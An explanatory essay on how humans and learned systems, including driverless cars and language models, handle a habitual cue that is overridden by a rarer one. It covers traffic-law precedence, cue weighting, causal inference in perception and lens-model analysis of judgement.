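# How Learned Systems Resolve Conflicting Cues When the Usual Signal Is Overridden

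## What is a cue, and what does it mean to override one?

A driver is waiting at a red traffic light when a police officer in the junction waves the cars forward. The driver should go despite the red light, then obey the light again once the officer stops directing traffic. In many decisions, people and machines come to rely on a signal because it is nearly always right, but occasionally a rarer signal should take precedence for a while. Driverless cars have failed to comply with police gestures, according to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on how such cars should deal with human instructions.

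For the driver at the red light, the law settles the matter. Under Article 6 of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the instructions of an authorised official directing traffic take precedence over signs, lights and road markings, and over the traffic regulations themselves. Article 5 puts lights above signs that regulate priority, and puts lights, signs and markings above the other rules. The German road traffic code, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes, has the same order. A Swedish website for learner drivers, in ikorkort.nu's *Common theory questions*, even poses the case of the red light and the officer, and its answer is to keep driving. From highest to lowest, the ranking runs:

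1. instructions from a police officer or other authorised official
2. traffic lights
3. road signs
4. general rules, such as giving way to traffic from the right

A higher level overrides a lower one only where the two deal with the same thing. A green light cancels a give-way sign, but the speed limit still applies. Under the German code, anyone obeying an officer still has a duty of care, so a driver waved forward must brake for a child in the road.

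### The basic terms

A *cue* is anything a system can observe that carries information about the right answer or action. The system may be a person, an image classifier, a language model or a car. For the driver, the traffic light is the *habitual cue*, which is nearly always right and which the driver has learned to follow. The officer is the *override cue*, which is rarer but, when present, determines the right action regardless of the habitual cue. A *cue conflict* occurs when two cues point to different answers. When an officer waves cars through a green light, the cues agree, so a driver who goes could be following either one.

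*Cue validity* is how well a cue predicts the right answer in the environment where the system works. It depends on the environment as much as on the cue. A traffic light usually has very high validity, but it may have almost none when an officer is directing traffic without regard to the lights.

A system can make two opposite errors. A *missed override* is following the habitual cue even though an override is in force, as when the driver stays at the red light while the officer waves them through. A *false override* is acting as if an override were in force when it is not, as when a driver mistakes a pedestrian's wave to a friend for a command and runs the red light.

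Counting only missed overrides is misleading, because a system can avoid them all by treating every case as an exception. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *The Model Says Walk* by testing cases in pairs. In one pair, a language model is asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance favours walking, but the car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. In the paired version, the person only wants to buy a gift card, so walking is right. *Selectivity* is the rate of choosing the override's action when the override applies, minus that rate when it does not. A system that always answers "drive" therefore has a selectivity of zero. Across 100 such pairs, human raters chose the override's action in 96.5% of judgements where the override applied and 9.8% where it did not, a selectivity of 0.867.

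The strength of a cue can be measured in *log-odds*. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally likely. If a red light alone makes a driver 99% sure that stopping is right, the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 99, or about 4.6.

On this scale, a system can combine cues by adding them, which is *weighing*. If the light (the habitual cue) contributes 4.6 units in favour of stopping and the officer's wave (the override cue) contributes 3 in favour of going, the total still favours stopping by 1.6. The driver stays put despite having seen the officer and taken the wave into account. The alternative is *gating*, in which the override cue determines whether the habitual cue counts at all. The light's 4.6 units then drop out of the sum,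 and even a weak cue from the officer is enough to make the driver go.

### Veto, replacement and reversal

Overrides differ in what they do to the habitual cue, and a system that handles one kind may fail at another.

A veto forces one action. In the United Nations convention's recommended gestures, an arm raised upright means "attention, stop" to all road users, whatever colour the light is, except drivers who can no longer stop safely or are already in the intersection. To obey a veto, a system has to detect it and know the response that goes with it, but needs no further information from the light.

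In a replacement, the new cue supplies its own instruction, which the system must read. German road markings are normally white. Yellow markings are temporary and, under the traffic code, cancel the white ones. A driver in roadworks who only stopped relying on the white lines would have no lane to follow. The driver also has to follow the yellow lines, which may cross white lines that are still plainly visible.

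The officer who waves traffic through a red light is another example, because a driver who knows that the officer is in charge still has to know which command to follow. Li, Gao and Fu (2026), in *RSC-GestureNet*, trained software to recognise eight Chinese police commands, including forward, left turn, right turn, lane changing, slow down and pull over.

A reversal changes what the habitual cue means. In countries that drive on the right, a driver overtaking a slower vehicle normally passes on the left. Under Article 11 of the convention, the driver passes on the right instead if the driver ahead has both signalled a left turn and moved over to the left to make it. The overtaking driver must still watch the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it, and only the side for passing changes.

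In log-odds terms, a veto or a replacement reduces the habitual cue's contribution to zero, while a reversal keeps its size and flips its sign. A mechanism that can only switch the habitual cue off will therefore handle raised arms and yellow lines correctly but get the overtaking case wrong.

### Onset, holding and release

*Onset* is the moment an override takes effect, *holding* is the period it stays in effect, and *release* is the return to the habitual cue when it ends.

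When a command begins, the typical error is a missed override, in which the system responds late or never. The system can also make a false override by mistaking an incidental movement for a command. Li and colleagues' gesture software works on video at 15 frames a second and updates its output every four frames. It gave the right label within ten updates of a new command in 98.8% of cases. Ten updates take about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 37 metres. The average delay was much shorter, at 0.153 seconds, but this excludes the time for decoding the video, extracting the officer's pose, planning and braking.

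The error during holding is to drop the override too early, which is easy to do because the override cue may become less noticeable while still in force. In Germany, an officer who stretches out one or both arms across the direction of travel stops the traffic on that road and releases the cross traffic. Under the code of the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the order continues as long as the officer keeps waving in the same direction or merely maintains the basic stance. The convention likewise lets the official lower the arms after making the gesture. A system that judged each video frame separately could see an officer standing with lowered arms, find no gesture, and go back to following a green light. This would be a missed override, even though the system responded correctly at first. To avoid it, the system needs some memory of what the officer did a few seconds ago.

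Memory creates the opposite risk when an override ends. A driver who remembers the officer may carry on as if the officer were still in charge, which is a false override. Often no signal marks the end of an override. When the officer walks away, the only evidence that the light counts again is that nobody is standing in the junction.

Keeping the output steady while a command is held also makes the system slower to detect the command when it begins. A system can avoid flickering between commands by waiting until several successive predictions agree. When Li and colleagues required more agreement, the output switched less often, but correct commands arrived later and overall accuracy on the running video fell. Their main setting therefore issues a command after a single sufficiently confident prediction and issues none when confidence is low. If a car's planner took the lack of a command as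 proof that no officer was present, it would follow the light and miss the override.

### Recognising an override and giving it priority

A car that drives past a waving officer may not have recognised the override cue, because it did not detect the person, did not identify them as an official, or misread the gesture. Or it may have recognised the cue but given it too little priority and followed the light. Article 6 of the convention addresses these failures in separate paragraphs. One requires officials directing traffic to be easily identifiable at a distance, by day and night, and another ranks their instructions above the lights. Making officials more visible helps drivers recognise them, but it does not help when a driver sees the officer and obeys the light anyway.

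Most of the technical work on police gestures addresses recognition. Li and colleagues note that an officer's signals can override traffic lights, and their software labels the current command correctly 93.33% of the time. But their experiments test only the labelling, and no car has to choose between the gesture and a light. *When Stopping Fails* describes another recogniser that was right almost 97% of the time, under controlled conditions and with a standard set of gestures. The same paper traces the incidents on the road to trouble with recognising human authority, and adds that driverless cars are inconsistent in how an uncertain recognition affects what they do next. A higher score on a gesture benchmark would not fix that inconsistency. However, an independent review by the testing company TÜV Süd found that some commercial robotaxis can respond to police gestures.

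Duncan and colleagues used the term goal neglect for a failure of priority in which a person disregards a requirement they have understood and remembered. *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* describes it as a common consequence of brain injury. A milder everyday version is the capture error, in which a more practised or more salient action displaces the intended one. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives the example of a person who sits down at the computer to pay bills, sees the email inbox and starts answering messages, despite knowing about the bills throughout.

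Language models allow a more direct check because researchers can examine their internal activity. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether the hidden constraint applied in questions of the car-wash type. The probe was right 94.5% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 88.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then used a prompt that stated the constraint outright and copied its activation into the model's processing of the original question. This moved Qwen3-14B's preference towards the correct answer by 6.4 units of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 600, but barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's preference (−0.07 units).

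GPT-OSS-20B appears to encode the constraint but not use it in the decision. However, a probe shows that information is present in the model, not that the model understands it, and it may partly pick up incidental differences in wording between the two versions of a question. The copying also replaced activity at only one layer and at the last word fragment of the prompt, so the constraint might still reach the decision by another route. Even so, the difference between the two models is large, and probe accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

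### Why this differs from a spurious correlation

Machine-learning researchers usually study misplaced reliance on a cue as a problem of spurious correlation. In the standard example, a classifier must distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, and most of the waterbirds in its training photographs appear in front of water. The classifier learns to rely on the background and misclassifies a landbird beside a lake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. The background is never relevant to what kind of bird is in the picture, so a classifier could ignore it completely and still do the task as intended.

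A traffic light is not spurious in that sense, or in the others in use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, note that in statistics "spurious" means non-causal, and that on a popular view a relationship is causal if changing one variable changes the other. Turning a light from green to red does change what the driver ought to do. Bell and Wang also surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the word, and found that they object to correlations that are irrelevant to the task, fail to generalise to new data, differ from what a human would use, or cause social or ethical harm. The traffic light is relevant, works in cities the driver has never visited, guides human drivers too, and is not generally harmful. An override temporarily suspends the light's authority, so while the officer is directing traffic, switching the light from red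 to green does not change what the driver should do.

The fault therefore lies in the learned rule, not in the cue. A *shortcut*, in the broad sense, is a rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. "Always obey the light" is a shortcut if the training data contain hardly any officers, even though obeying the light is correct on almost every journey.

This also rules out the most obvious fix, which is to make the system unlearn the cue. One can try to make the waterbird classifier unlearn the background, but even that may hurt its performance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off which implies that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data. Unlearning a valid habitual cue does much more harm, because the cue is also needed on new roads and in new cities. A car that had unlearned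 traffic lights would no longer miss an officer's signal because of them, but it would be unsafe at every junction without an officer.

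## How should a system combine cues that disagree?

Most of the theory of combining cues comes from research on perception, where two senses give information about the same object and neither is exact. In the standard theory, the system weighs the cues. This works when they disagree only because of measurement errors, but fails when they concern different things. Two later ideas, robust integration and causal inference, deal with larger disagreements and come closer to the problem of the driver who sees both a red light and a waving officer.

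### Weighing cues by reliability

Suppose two instruments measure the same length, and one reads 10 and the other 14. Neither is biased and their errors are independent, but the errors of the first have a standard deviation of 1 and those of the second a standard deviation of 2. (The standard deviation is the typical size of an error, and its square is the variance.) If a combined estimate gives weight w to the first reading and 1 − w to the second, its variance is

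w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. The best weight makes this variance as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives 2wσ₁² = 2(1 − w)σ₂², and therefore

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each cue's weight is its inverse variance divided by the sum of the inverse variances, and the same rule holds for three or more cues. Here the inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 10.8 and its variance is 0.8, lower than the better instrument's variance of 1. A plain average would give 12 with a variance of 1.25, so discarding the poorer reading would be better than counting it equally.

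For a choice between two actions, the equivalent rule is to add log-odds. Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) adds the contributions of two pieces of evidence if they are independent once the right answer is fixed, so weighing them is the correct method under that condition.

People come close to the rule in some tasks. Ernst and Banks (2002) had four observers judge which of two horizontal bars, each about 55 mm high, was taller. Observers saw the bars in a stereoscopic display, felt them between finger and thumb through force-feedback devices, or did both, for one second each. Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. By touch, observers needed a height difference of about 8.5% to pick out the taller bar 84% of the time. By sight, they needed 4% with the clear image and 20% with the noisiest one. Given these thresholds, sight should get a weight of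 about 0.82 under the rule with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

The researchers then made the seen and felt heights of one bar differ by up to 6 mm and looked for the bar that seemed equally tall among those whose seen and felt heights agreed. As the image got noisier, the match moved from the seen height towards the felt height, roughly as predicted. Observers were also more precise with both senses than with either alone. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so observers must have set the weights during each one-second presentation.

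Later results are more mixed. Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues (2025), in *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, asked thirty people which of two jars of sand was heavier. Twenty-four were more precise when they could both see and hold the jars than with their better single cue, but the group was less precise than optimal combination would allow. Another thirty people spent about an hour learning that the angle of lines printed on a jar indicated its weight. They could then judge weight from the lines roughly as well as by holding the jars, but having both cues made them no more precise than the better cue alone. This suggests that people can learn to use a new cue without combining it with a familiar one, at least after brief training.

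*Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues* (2023) reports three experiments that challenge the probabilistic account itself, including the assumption that the visual system has access to each cue's reliability. Inverse-variance weighting is therefore better supported as a standard for how a system should combine noisy readings of one quantity than as a description of how brains do it.

### Where averaging fails

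The variance formula does not include the readings. If the two instruments had read 10 and 40, the combined estimate would be 16 and its variance would still be 0.8. But 16 is six standard deviations from the first reading and twelve from the second. Anyone looking at those numbers would suspect that an instrument was broken or that the two had measured different objects. The formula cannot reveal either problem because it assumes there is only one quantity to measure. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, similarly criticizes classic theories of cue integration for offering no principled account of signals that are inconsistent or may come from different sources.

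Averaging can be even worse when the cues concern actions. In German roadworks, a car that averages the path marked by the white lines with the one marked by the temporary yellow lines will follow neither lane, unless one weight is zero. A car that compromises between waiting at the red light and obeying the officer's wave would stop in the middle of the junction.

Ernst and Banks tested only small conflicts between sight and touch. The seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%, and none of the four observers noticed any conflict. Ernst and Banks suggested that people might discount one of the senses if the difference were larger.

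### Dropping one of the cues

Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) named robustness as a key issue in how people combine cues to depth. In *robust integration*, a cue loses influence as its conflict with another cue grows, much as a statistician might discard an outlier.

Girshick and Banks studied how people judge a surface's slant from texture and from binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images. Rideaux and Welchman (2018) summarise the data in *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*. A small conflict between the cues drew the perceived slant away from the more reliable cue, but the perceived slant returned to that cue as the conflict increased. People's precision also fell and then recovered.

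One explanation is that a large conflict changes how a person interprets a cue. *Robust cue integration* (Knill, 2007) gives the example of an ellipse in an image, which could be a circle seen at an angle. Its flattening reveals the slant of the surface if the figure is a circle, but reveals very little if it could be an ellipse of any shape. In Knill's illustration, 90% of such figures are circles and 10% are random ellipses. When binocular disparity indicates roughly the slant that a circle would have, the best estimate is close to an ordinary weighted average of the two cues. When the two cues are far apart, the figure is probably not a circle, and the shape cue loses most of its influence. In Knill's two experiments, people gave the shape cue smoothly decreasing weight as the conflict grew, but the weight did not reach zero. A model with this kind of mixture fitted their judgements well.

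Rideaux and Welchman proposed a way for a network of neurons to do something similar. In their model, some units respond to slant from disparity and others to slant from texture. A further layer contains units tuned to particular pairs of these slants, and most of them respond best to mismatched pairs, which do not correspond to real objects. Units tuned to matched pairs add support for a slant, while those tuned to strongly mismatched pairs subtract it. When the cues conflict, the subtraction mainly reduces support for a compromise between them, which leaves the more reliable cue with the most support.

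To look for this suppression in people, the researchers measured GABA, the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter, in a visual region involved in combining depth cues. Among 18 people, those with more GABA there were more sensitive to slant when the cues conflicted (a correlation of 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.91), but not when the cues agreed or when only one was available. The researchers also applied a weak electric current over the region. One polarity of the current reduced sensitivity to combined cues whether or not they agreed. This suggests that the region helps combine cues, but it does not show that suppression resolves conflicts. The model gave the more reliable cue an average weight of 0.87, whereas people gave it only 0.53. Rideaux and Welchman suggest that a bias in how people saw the texture made the conflict smaller than intended.

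A system that resolves a conflict by dropping a cue may drop the correct one. McManus and Harris (2023), in *Enhancement of visual cues to self-motion during a visual/vestibular conflict*, had 41 people lie down while a headset showed them an upright virtual world. Some felt that they were standing. McManus and Harris had expected these people to rely more on vision than the others did in a separate test of which way up things looked, but they relied less on vision and more on gravity. McManus and Harris suggest that the large conflict made these people ignore gravity altogether when the illusion occurred. This explanation is tentative because they had not predicted the result. If it is right, these people discarded the correct cue, since they really were lying down.

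Knill mentions two ways of choosing which cue to veto. A system can drop the least reliable cue or, when there are several, the one most at odds with the rest. Both tend to favour the habitual cue, which is a serious problem for overrides. The traffic light is bright, standardised and right nearly every day. When it is red, the stop line and the cars waiting in the next lane also favour stopping, so the officer waving drivers through is the outlier. *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* describes experiments in which observers judged the average colour or shape of many items and gave less weight to unusual ones. Discounting outliers can protect an average from stray errors, but at the junction it would make the driver miss the override.

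### Inferring whether the cues share a cause

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built the doubt about whether two cues belong together into the theory itself. A flash and a sound may come from one object, in which case an observer should combine their positions, or from two objects, in which case the observer should keep them apart. Their model has four steps:

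1. The observer starts with a prior probability, p_common, that the two cues share a cause.
2. The observer works out two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the two readings under each hypothesis. If the cause is shared, both readings scatter around one position, so a wide gap between them requires large errors. If the causes are separate, their positions vary independently and a wide gap is unremarkable.
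3. Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior probability of a shared cause. This is p_common × L_shared, divided by the sum of p_common × L_shared and (1 − p_common) × L_separate, where the Ls are the likelihoods.
4. The observer makes one estimate for each hypothesis and averages the two estimates in proportion to the posterior probabilities.

If the system assumes that the cues share a cause, its estimate is their reliability-weighted average, pulled further towards positions that are likely in advance. Classic weighting is therefore the special case in which p_common equals 1.

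Suppose the two instruments again have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and separate causes would each vary with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that shared and separate causes are equally likely beforehand, and that the gap between the readings is the only evidence. If the cause is shared, the gap has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5. If the causes are separate, their own variances are added, giving 5 + 10² + 10² = 205. The likelihoods are the heights of these two bell curves at the observed gap. For a gap of 2 they are 0.120 and 0.028, so the probability of a shared cause is 0.120 / (0.120 + 0.028), or 0.81. For a gap of 10 they are 0.000008 and 0.022, so the probability of a shared cause is about 0.0004.

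The table gives the resulting estimates for the second, less precise cue when the first reading is 10. It leaves out the pull towards likely positions.

| Second reading | Gap | Probability of a shared cause | Estimate if the cause is shared | Final estimate for the second cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.81 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.57 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0004 | 12.0 | 20.0 |

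The first cue pulls the estimate for the second by 1.3 units when the gap between them is 2 and by 1.8 when it is 4, but hardly at all when it is 10. With plain averaging, the pull would keep growing with the gap.

Körding and colleagues tested the model on nineteen students. On each trial, a brief flash appeared at one of five positions, spaced 5 degrees apart, while a burst of noise seemed to come from one of the same positions. The students pressed buttons to report where they saw the flash and heard the sound. Vision was much more precise than hearing, with a fitted standard deviation of 2.1 degrees against 9.2. If the students had always combined the two, vision would have had a weight of about 0.95, and the sound would have seemed to come from almost the same place as the flash. The flash actually pulled the reported location of the sound much less than this, and the pull was a smaller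 fraction of the distance between them when that distance was larger.

With four fitted parameters, the causal inference model accounted for 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for a model that always combined the cues. The fitted prior probability of a shared cause was 0.28. In the worked example, that prior would lower the probability of a shared cause from 0.81 to 0.63.

The model also explained an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to the sound and said whether it had the same cause as the flash. When they judged the causes to be separate, they tended to place the sound further from the flash than it really was. According to Körding and colleagues, this is a selection effect. People conclude that there were two causes on the trials where random error moves the heard position away from the flash.

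### Which data require causal inference?

The theory has been applied beyond flashes and sounds. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* (2026) lists applications including the rubber hand illusion and the size-weight illusion. In *Bayesian causal inference*, Shams and Beierholm (2022) present the theory as a unifying one for neuroscience.

Even when a causal inference model fits people's responses well, they may not be carrying out the inference. *Decoding self-motion* (Sun, Chen and Zeng, 2026) reviews experiments in which vision conflicts with the vestibular sense, the inner ear's sense of movement and gravity. People give more weight to the more reliable sense, but ordinary averaging also predicts this. The influence of one sense on the other fades as the conflict grows, but robust integration predicts that too. The same fading would appear if a person combined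 the cues up to some fixed gap and separated them beyond it, because noise would blur the sharp cut-off into a smooth curve. A good result shows only that a model fits better than the models it was tested against, and many studies have tested causal inference mainly against forced combination.

In the original experiment, Körding and colleagues compared their model with several others by log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which each unit makes the data about 2.7 times as probable. A model that always combined the cues fit worse by an average of 311 units per person, while one that never combined them fit worse by only 25. A model by Roach and colleagues, which assumes that the two positions usually lie close together but may differ by any amount, fit worse by 18. Eighteen units is still strong evidence about the exact form of the rule, but not about the broad finding that people combine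 nearby cues and separate distant ones.

A better test changes the likely source of a cue. Sun and colleagues cite Dokka and colleagues (2019), who studied how people judge which direction they are moving. Visual motion influenced these judgements more when it fitted the person's own movement, and less when a separately moving object was the more plausible source. A rule that responds only to the size of the conflict would not explain this.

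Even so, the exact calculation people use is still uncertain. Acerbi and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge their direction of movement and to say whether the visual and vestibular cues came from the same event. The combined data suggested that people don't always merge the cues, but a rule with a fixed cut-off explained the data at least as well as a full Bayesian decision. People evidently consider where a cue comes from, but they may use a simpler rule than the Bayesian one.

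### An override changes which cue governs

In the flash-and-sound experiment, observers were unsure where the sound came from, and the flash might help them locate it. The driver at the junction may see clearly both that the light is red and that the officer is waving. Better eyesight would not resolve this conflict, because the wave is not a second, noisier reading of the light.

A driver using causal inference would correctly conclude that the two signals have separate causes, the light's controller and the officer's decision. But the driver would then have two separate estimates and no indication of which to act on. In the laboratory, the task determines which estimate is relevant. Sun and colleagues explain that when people treat the cues as separate, the vestibular estimate is relevant for reporting their bodily movement, and the visual estimate is relevant for reporting visual motion.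 On the road, the officer's presence changes which cue is relevant.

The model that fits an override therefore needs a hidden state, which is whether an override is in force or not. If it is, the officer's command determines the right action. If it is not, the light does. The driver cannot observe this state directly and has to infer it from evidence such as the person's uniform, their position in the junction and their gestures. The probability that going is right is then

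P(override) × P(the command is "go") + (1 − P(override)) × P(going is right according to the light)

Suppose the driver is 95% sure that an override is in force and 90% sure that the wave means "go", and the red light alone would give going a 1% chance of being right. The probability that going is right is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.86. If the light were a hundred times more trustworthy, so that the 1% became 0.01%, the answer would still be about 0.86. Under weighing, the same change would double the light's contribution from 4.6 to 9.2 units of log-odds, and an officer's wave worth 3 units would fall short by 6.2 units instead of 1.6. In the hidden-state model, the light matters only to the extent that the override may not be in force. Complete gating is the limiting case in which the driver is certain of the override. How high the probability must be before the driver should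 go depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

Adding log-odds fails here because it works only if each cue carries the same evidence whatever the other shows, and an officer makes the light invalid. A very large weight for officers can hide this fault. At 6 units, the officer's signal outweighs the light's 4.6 and the car goes. But if cars that have stopped for the light in the next lane add 2 units, the total for stopping is 6.6 and the car stops. To tell a large weight from a real gate, researchers have to vary the strength of the habitual evidence and see whether the answer changes, and they have tried this with language models.

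Perception research supplies the main idea, which is to infer the state of affairs behind the cues and keep both possibilities open while it is uncertain. Like the last step of Körding and colleagues' model, the hidden-state formula weights each of two candidate answers by the probability of its hypothesis. Knill's ellipses are an even closer parallel, because a hidden fact about the figure determines how much its shape can reveal about slant, just as a hidden fact about the junction determines how much the light can reveal about what to do. Körding and colleagues also note that similar statistical principles explain how people reason more deliberately about hidden causes, for example when several people in a small town develop the same rare cancer. This makes it plausible that the approach extends to learned rules. However, none of these experiments gave one cue authority over another.

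In the laboratory tasks, a wide gap between the cues is a major sign that they should be kept apart. At a traffic light, though, the main evidence for the hidden state has to be who is signalling. An officer can wave cars through a green light, and a pedestrian can wave to a friend at a red one. A system that relied on disagreement to detect overrides would miss the officer and might obey the pedestrian.

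The system also has to keep a cue's precision separate from its authority. At dusk, a driver may see the red light clearly and the officer's arm poorly. Reliability weighting would shift the decision towards the light. Under the United Nations convention's ranking, the poor view makes the command uncertain but gives the light no additional authority. If the driver is still 95% sure that an override is in force but only 60% sure that the gesture means "go", the probability that going is right falls to 0.57. The driver then has a reason to slow down and look again, almost entirely because the gesture is unclear rather than because the light is red.

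The perceptual model's final step, averaging, also needs to change. Averaging two estimates of a sound's position minimises the expected squared error, and the sound could actually be halfway between them. A driver has to either stop or go, so the average can serve only as a probability for making that choice. For a reversal, such as overtaking a vehicle that is turning left, the model also needs to describe how the habitual cue changes its meaning, which it would not do if it treated the cues as separate.

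The laboratory model also leaves out time. Körding and colleagues treated each flash and sound as a separate case with the same prior probability of a shared cause. But an override can outlast the gesture that began it, so the prior at each moment should depend on what the driver saw just before.

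## How can a system be right almost always and still ignore the decisive cue?

Psychologists who study judgement use the *lens model* to split a judge's accuracy into parts. It can show whether errors come from poor cues, the wrong weights or inconsistent use of the right weights. It also shows how a system can score almost perfectly on every part and still be wrong whenever the usual signal is overridden.

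### The lens model and its equation

Egon Brunswik developed the model to describe visual perception, starting from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgement in 1955. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, one side of the model is the state of the world, such as tomorrow's weather, which the judge cannot observe directly. The other side is the judgement. Between them are the cues, which act as the judge's lens on the world. A cue's link to the world is its cue validity, and its link to the judgement is its *cue use*, meaning how strongly the judgement varies with the cue.

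Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. This could mean either that the inkblot responses contained little information about IQ or that the psychologists used them badly.

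To find out, a researcher fits two linear regressions to the same cases. One predicts the truth from the cues, and the other predicts the judgements from the same cues. Each regression multiplies every cue by a weight and adds the results. The lens model equation, in the form Tucker gave it in 1964, is then

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, *achievement*, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
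- R_e, *predictability*, is the correlation between the truth and the regression's predictions of it. It is low when the cues contain little information.
- R_s, *consistency*, is the correlation between the judgements and the regression's predictions of them. It is low when a judge gives different answers to identical cases.
- G, *matching*, is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is 1 when the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the regression for the truth.
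- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts that the regressions fail to predict. It is positive when the judge departs from a linear pattern in the same cases and the same direction as the truth does.

The two square roots measure how much each regression leaves unexplained. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the equation a mathematical identity, so it holds even for a judge who does not add up cues. But both regressions only add up cues, so if one cue changes what another means, as in gating, a judge's skill at handling this is reflected only in C.

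### What studies of human judges found

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged these terms over 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.) The means were 0.55 for achievement, 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. The median of C was 0. At these averages, the C term adds only about 0.02 to achievement.

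Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, pooled 49 tasks in which judges received no feedback. After correcting for measurement error and other artefacts, they estimated achievement at 0.45, G at 0.77, R_e at 0.81 and R_s at 0.85. They left out C because earlier research had found that it averaged only 0.08.

These low values do not show that people rarely use one cue to decide how to read another. When experimental papers gave no value for C, as many did not, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which they thought reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. If the truth in an experiment is a weighted sum of cues plus random noise, C should be close to zero however people use the cues. The studies were also short, with an average of 88 judgements per person. If an override applied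 at random in 1 case in 1,000, about 92% of runs of that length would contain no overrides.

C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. If we combine these with each group's other averages, the C term accounts for about 0.06 of the experts' achievement of 0.49 and about 0.01 of the novices' 0.56. Some of C may reflect knowledge of exceptions, but C also rises when judges use a cue that the researcher left out of the regressions. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that this happened in tasks where judges had to find or infer the cues themselves. C averaged 0.13 in those tasks, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied the cues.

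Because C usually adds so little, some researchers have proposed replacing judges with linear models of their own judgements. Such a model keeps the judge's weights but removes the inconsistency, so its correlation with the truth is G·R_e. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had used 861 personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist, although the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. Kaufmann and Wittmann's meta-analysis of 35 studies also favoured the models.

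A model can miss a rare fact that should overrule its usual prediction, which this literature calls the broken-leg problem. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, models had an average advantage of 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts may have nonlinear knowledge that a linear model does not capture.

### A reversal in 1 case in 1,000

Suppose the habitual cue is +1 or −1, equally often. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the right answer matches the cue. In the remaining case, a context signal is present and the right answer is the opposite of the cue. This reversal is like the rule for overtaking a vehicle that is turning left. The signal is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and it is equally likely to appear with either cue value.

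A system that ignores the signal is right 99.9% of the time. Since both answers are equally common, its correlation with the truth is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, or 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998. But it is wrong in every override case, and its selectivity is zero.

The regression for the truth does not reveal the problem. The right answer is +1 half the time and −1 half the time whether or not the signal is present, so the signal alone has zero correlation with the answer and the regression gives it no weight. The habitual cue has a weight of 0.998, and R_e is also 0.998.

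For the system that ignores the signal, G and R_s are both 1. The C term is zero because the regression predicts its judgements perfectly. Achievement is 1 × 0.998 × 1 = 0.998, so the shortfall appears to come entirely from the environment.

A system that obeys the signal is right every time, so its judgements are identical to the truth. That makes R_s equal to R_e, at 0.998, and the linear part of the equation is 1 × 0.998 × 0.998, or 0.996. The two sets of residuals are also identical, which makes C equal to 1. The C term is then

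1 × √(1 − 0.998²) × √(1 − 0.998²) = 1 − 0.998² ≈ 0.004

and achievement is 1. The linear part is slightly smaller than for the system that ignores the signal, so the whole gain comes from the C term.

The obedient system is perfectly consistent, but its R_s has fallen because the linear regression treats a correct exception like an erratic answer. A system that ignored the signal and reversed its answer at random in 1 case in 1,000 would have the same G and R_s as the obedient one, and of these measures of the judge, only C would differ.

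| System | Right overall | Right in override cases | G | R_s | C | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 99.9% | 0% | 1 | 1 | undefined (no residuals) | 0.998 |
| Obeys the signal | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.998 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Reverses at random | 99.8% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.996 |

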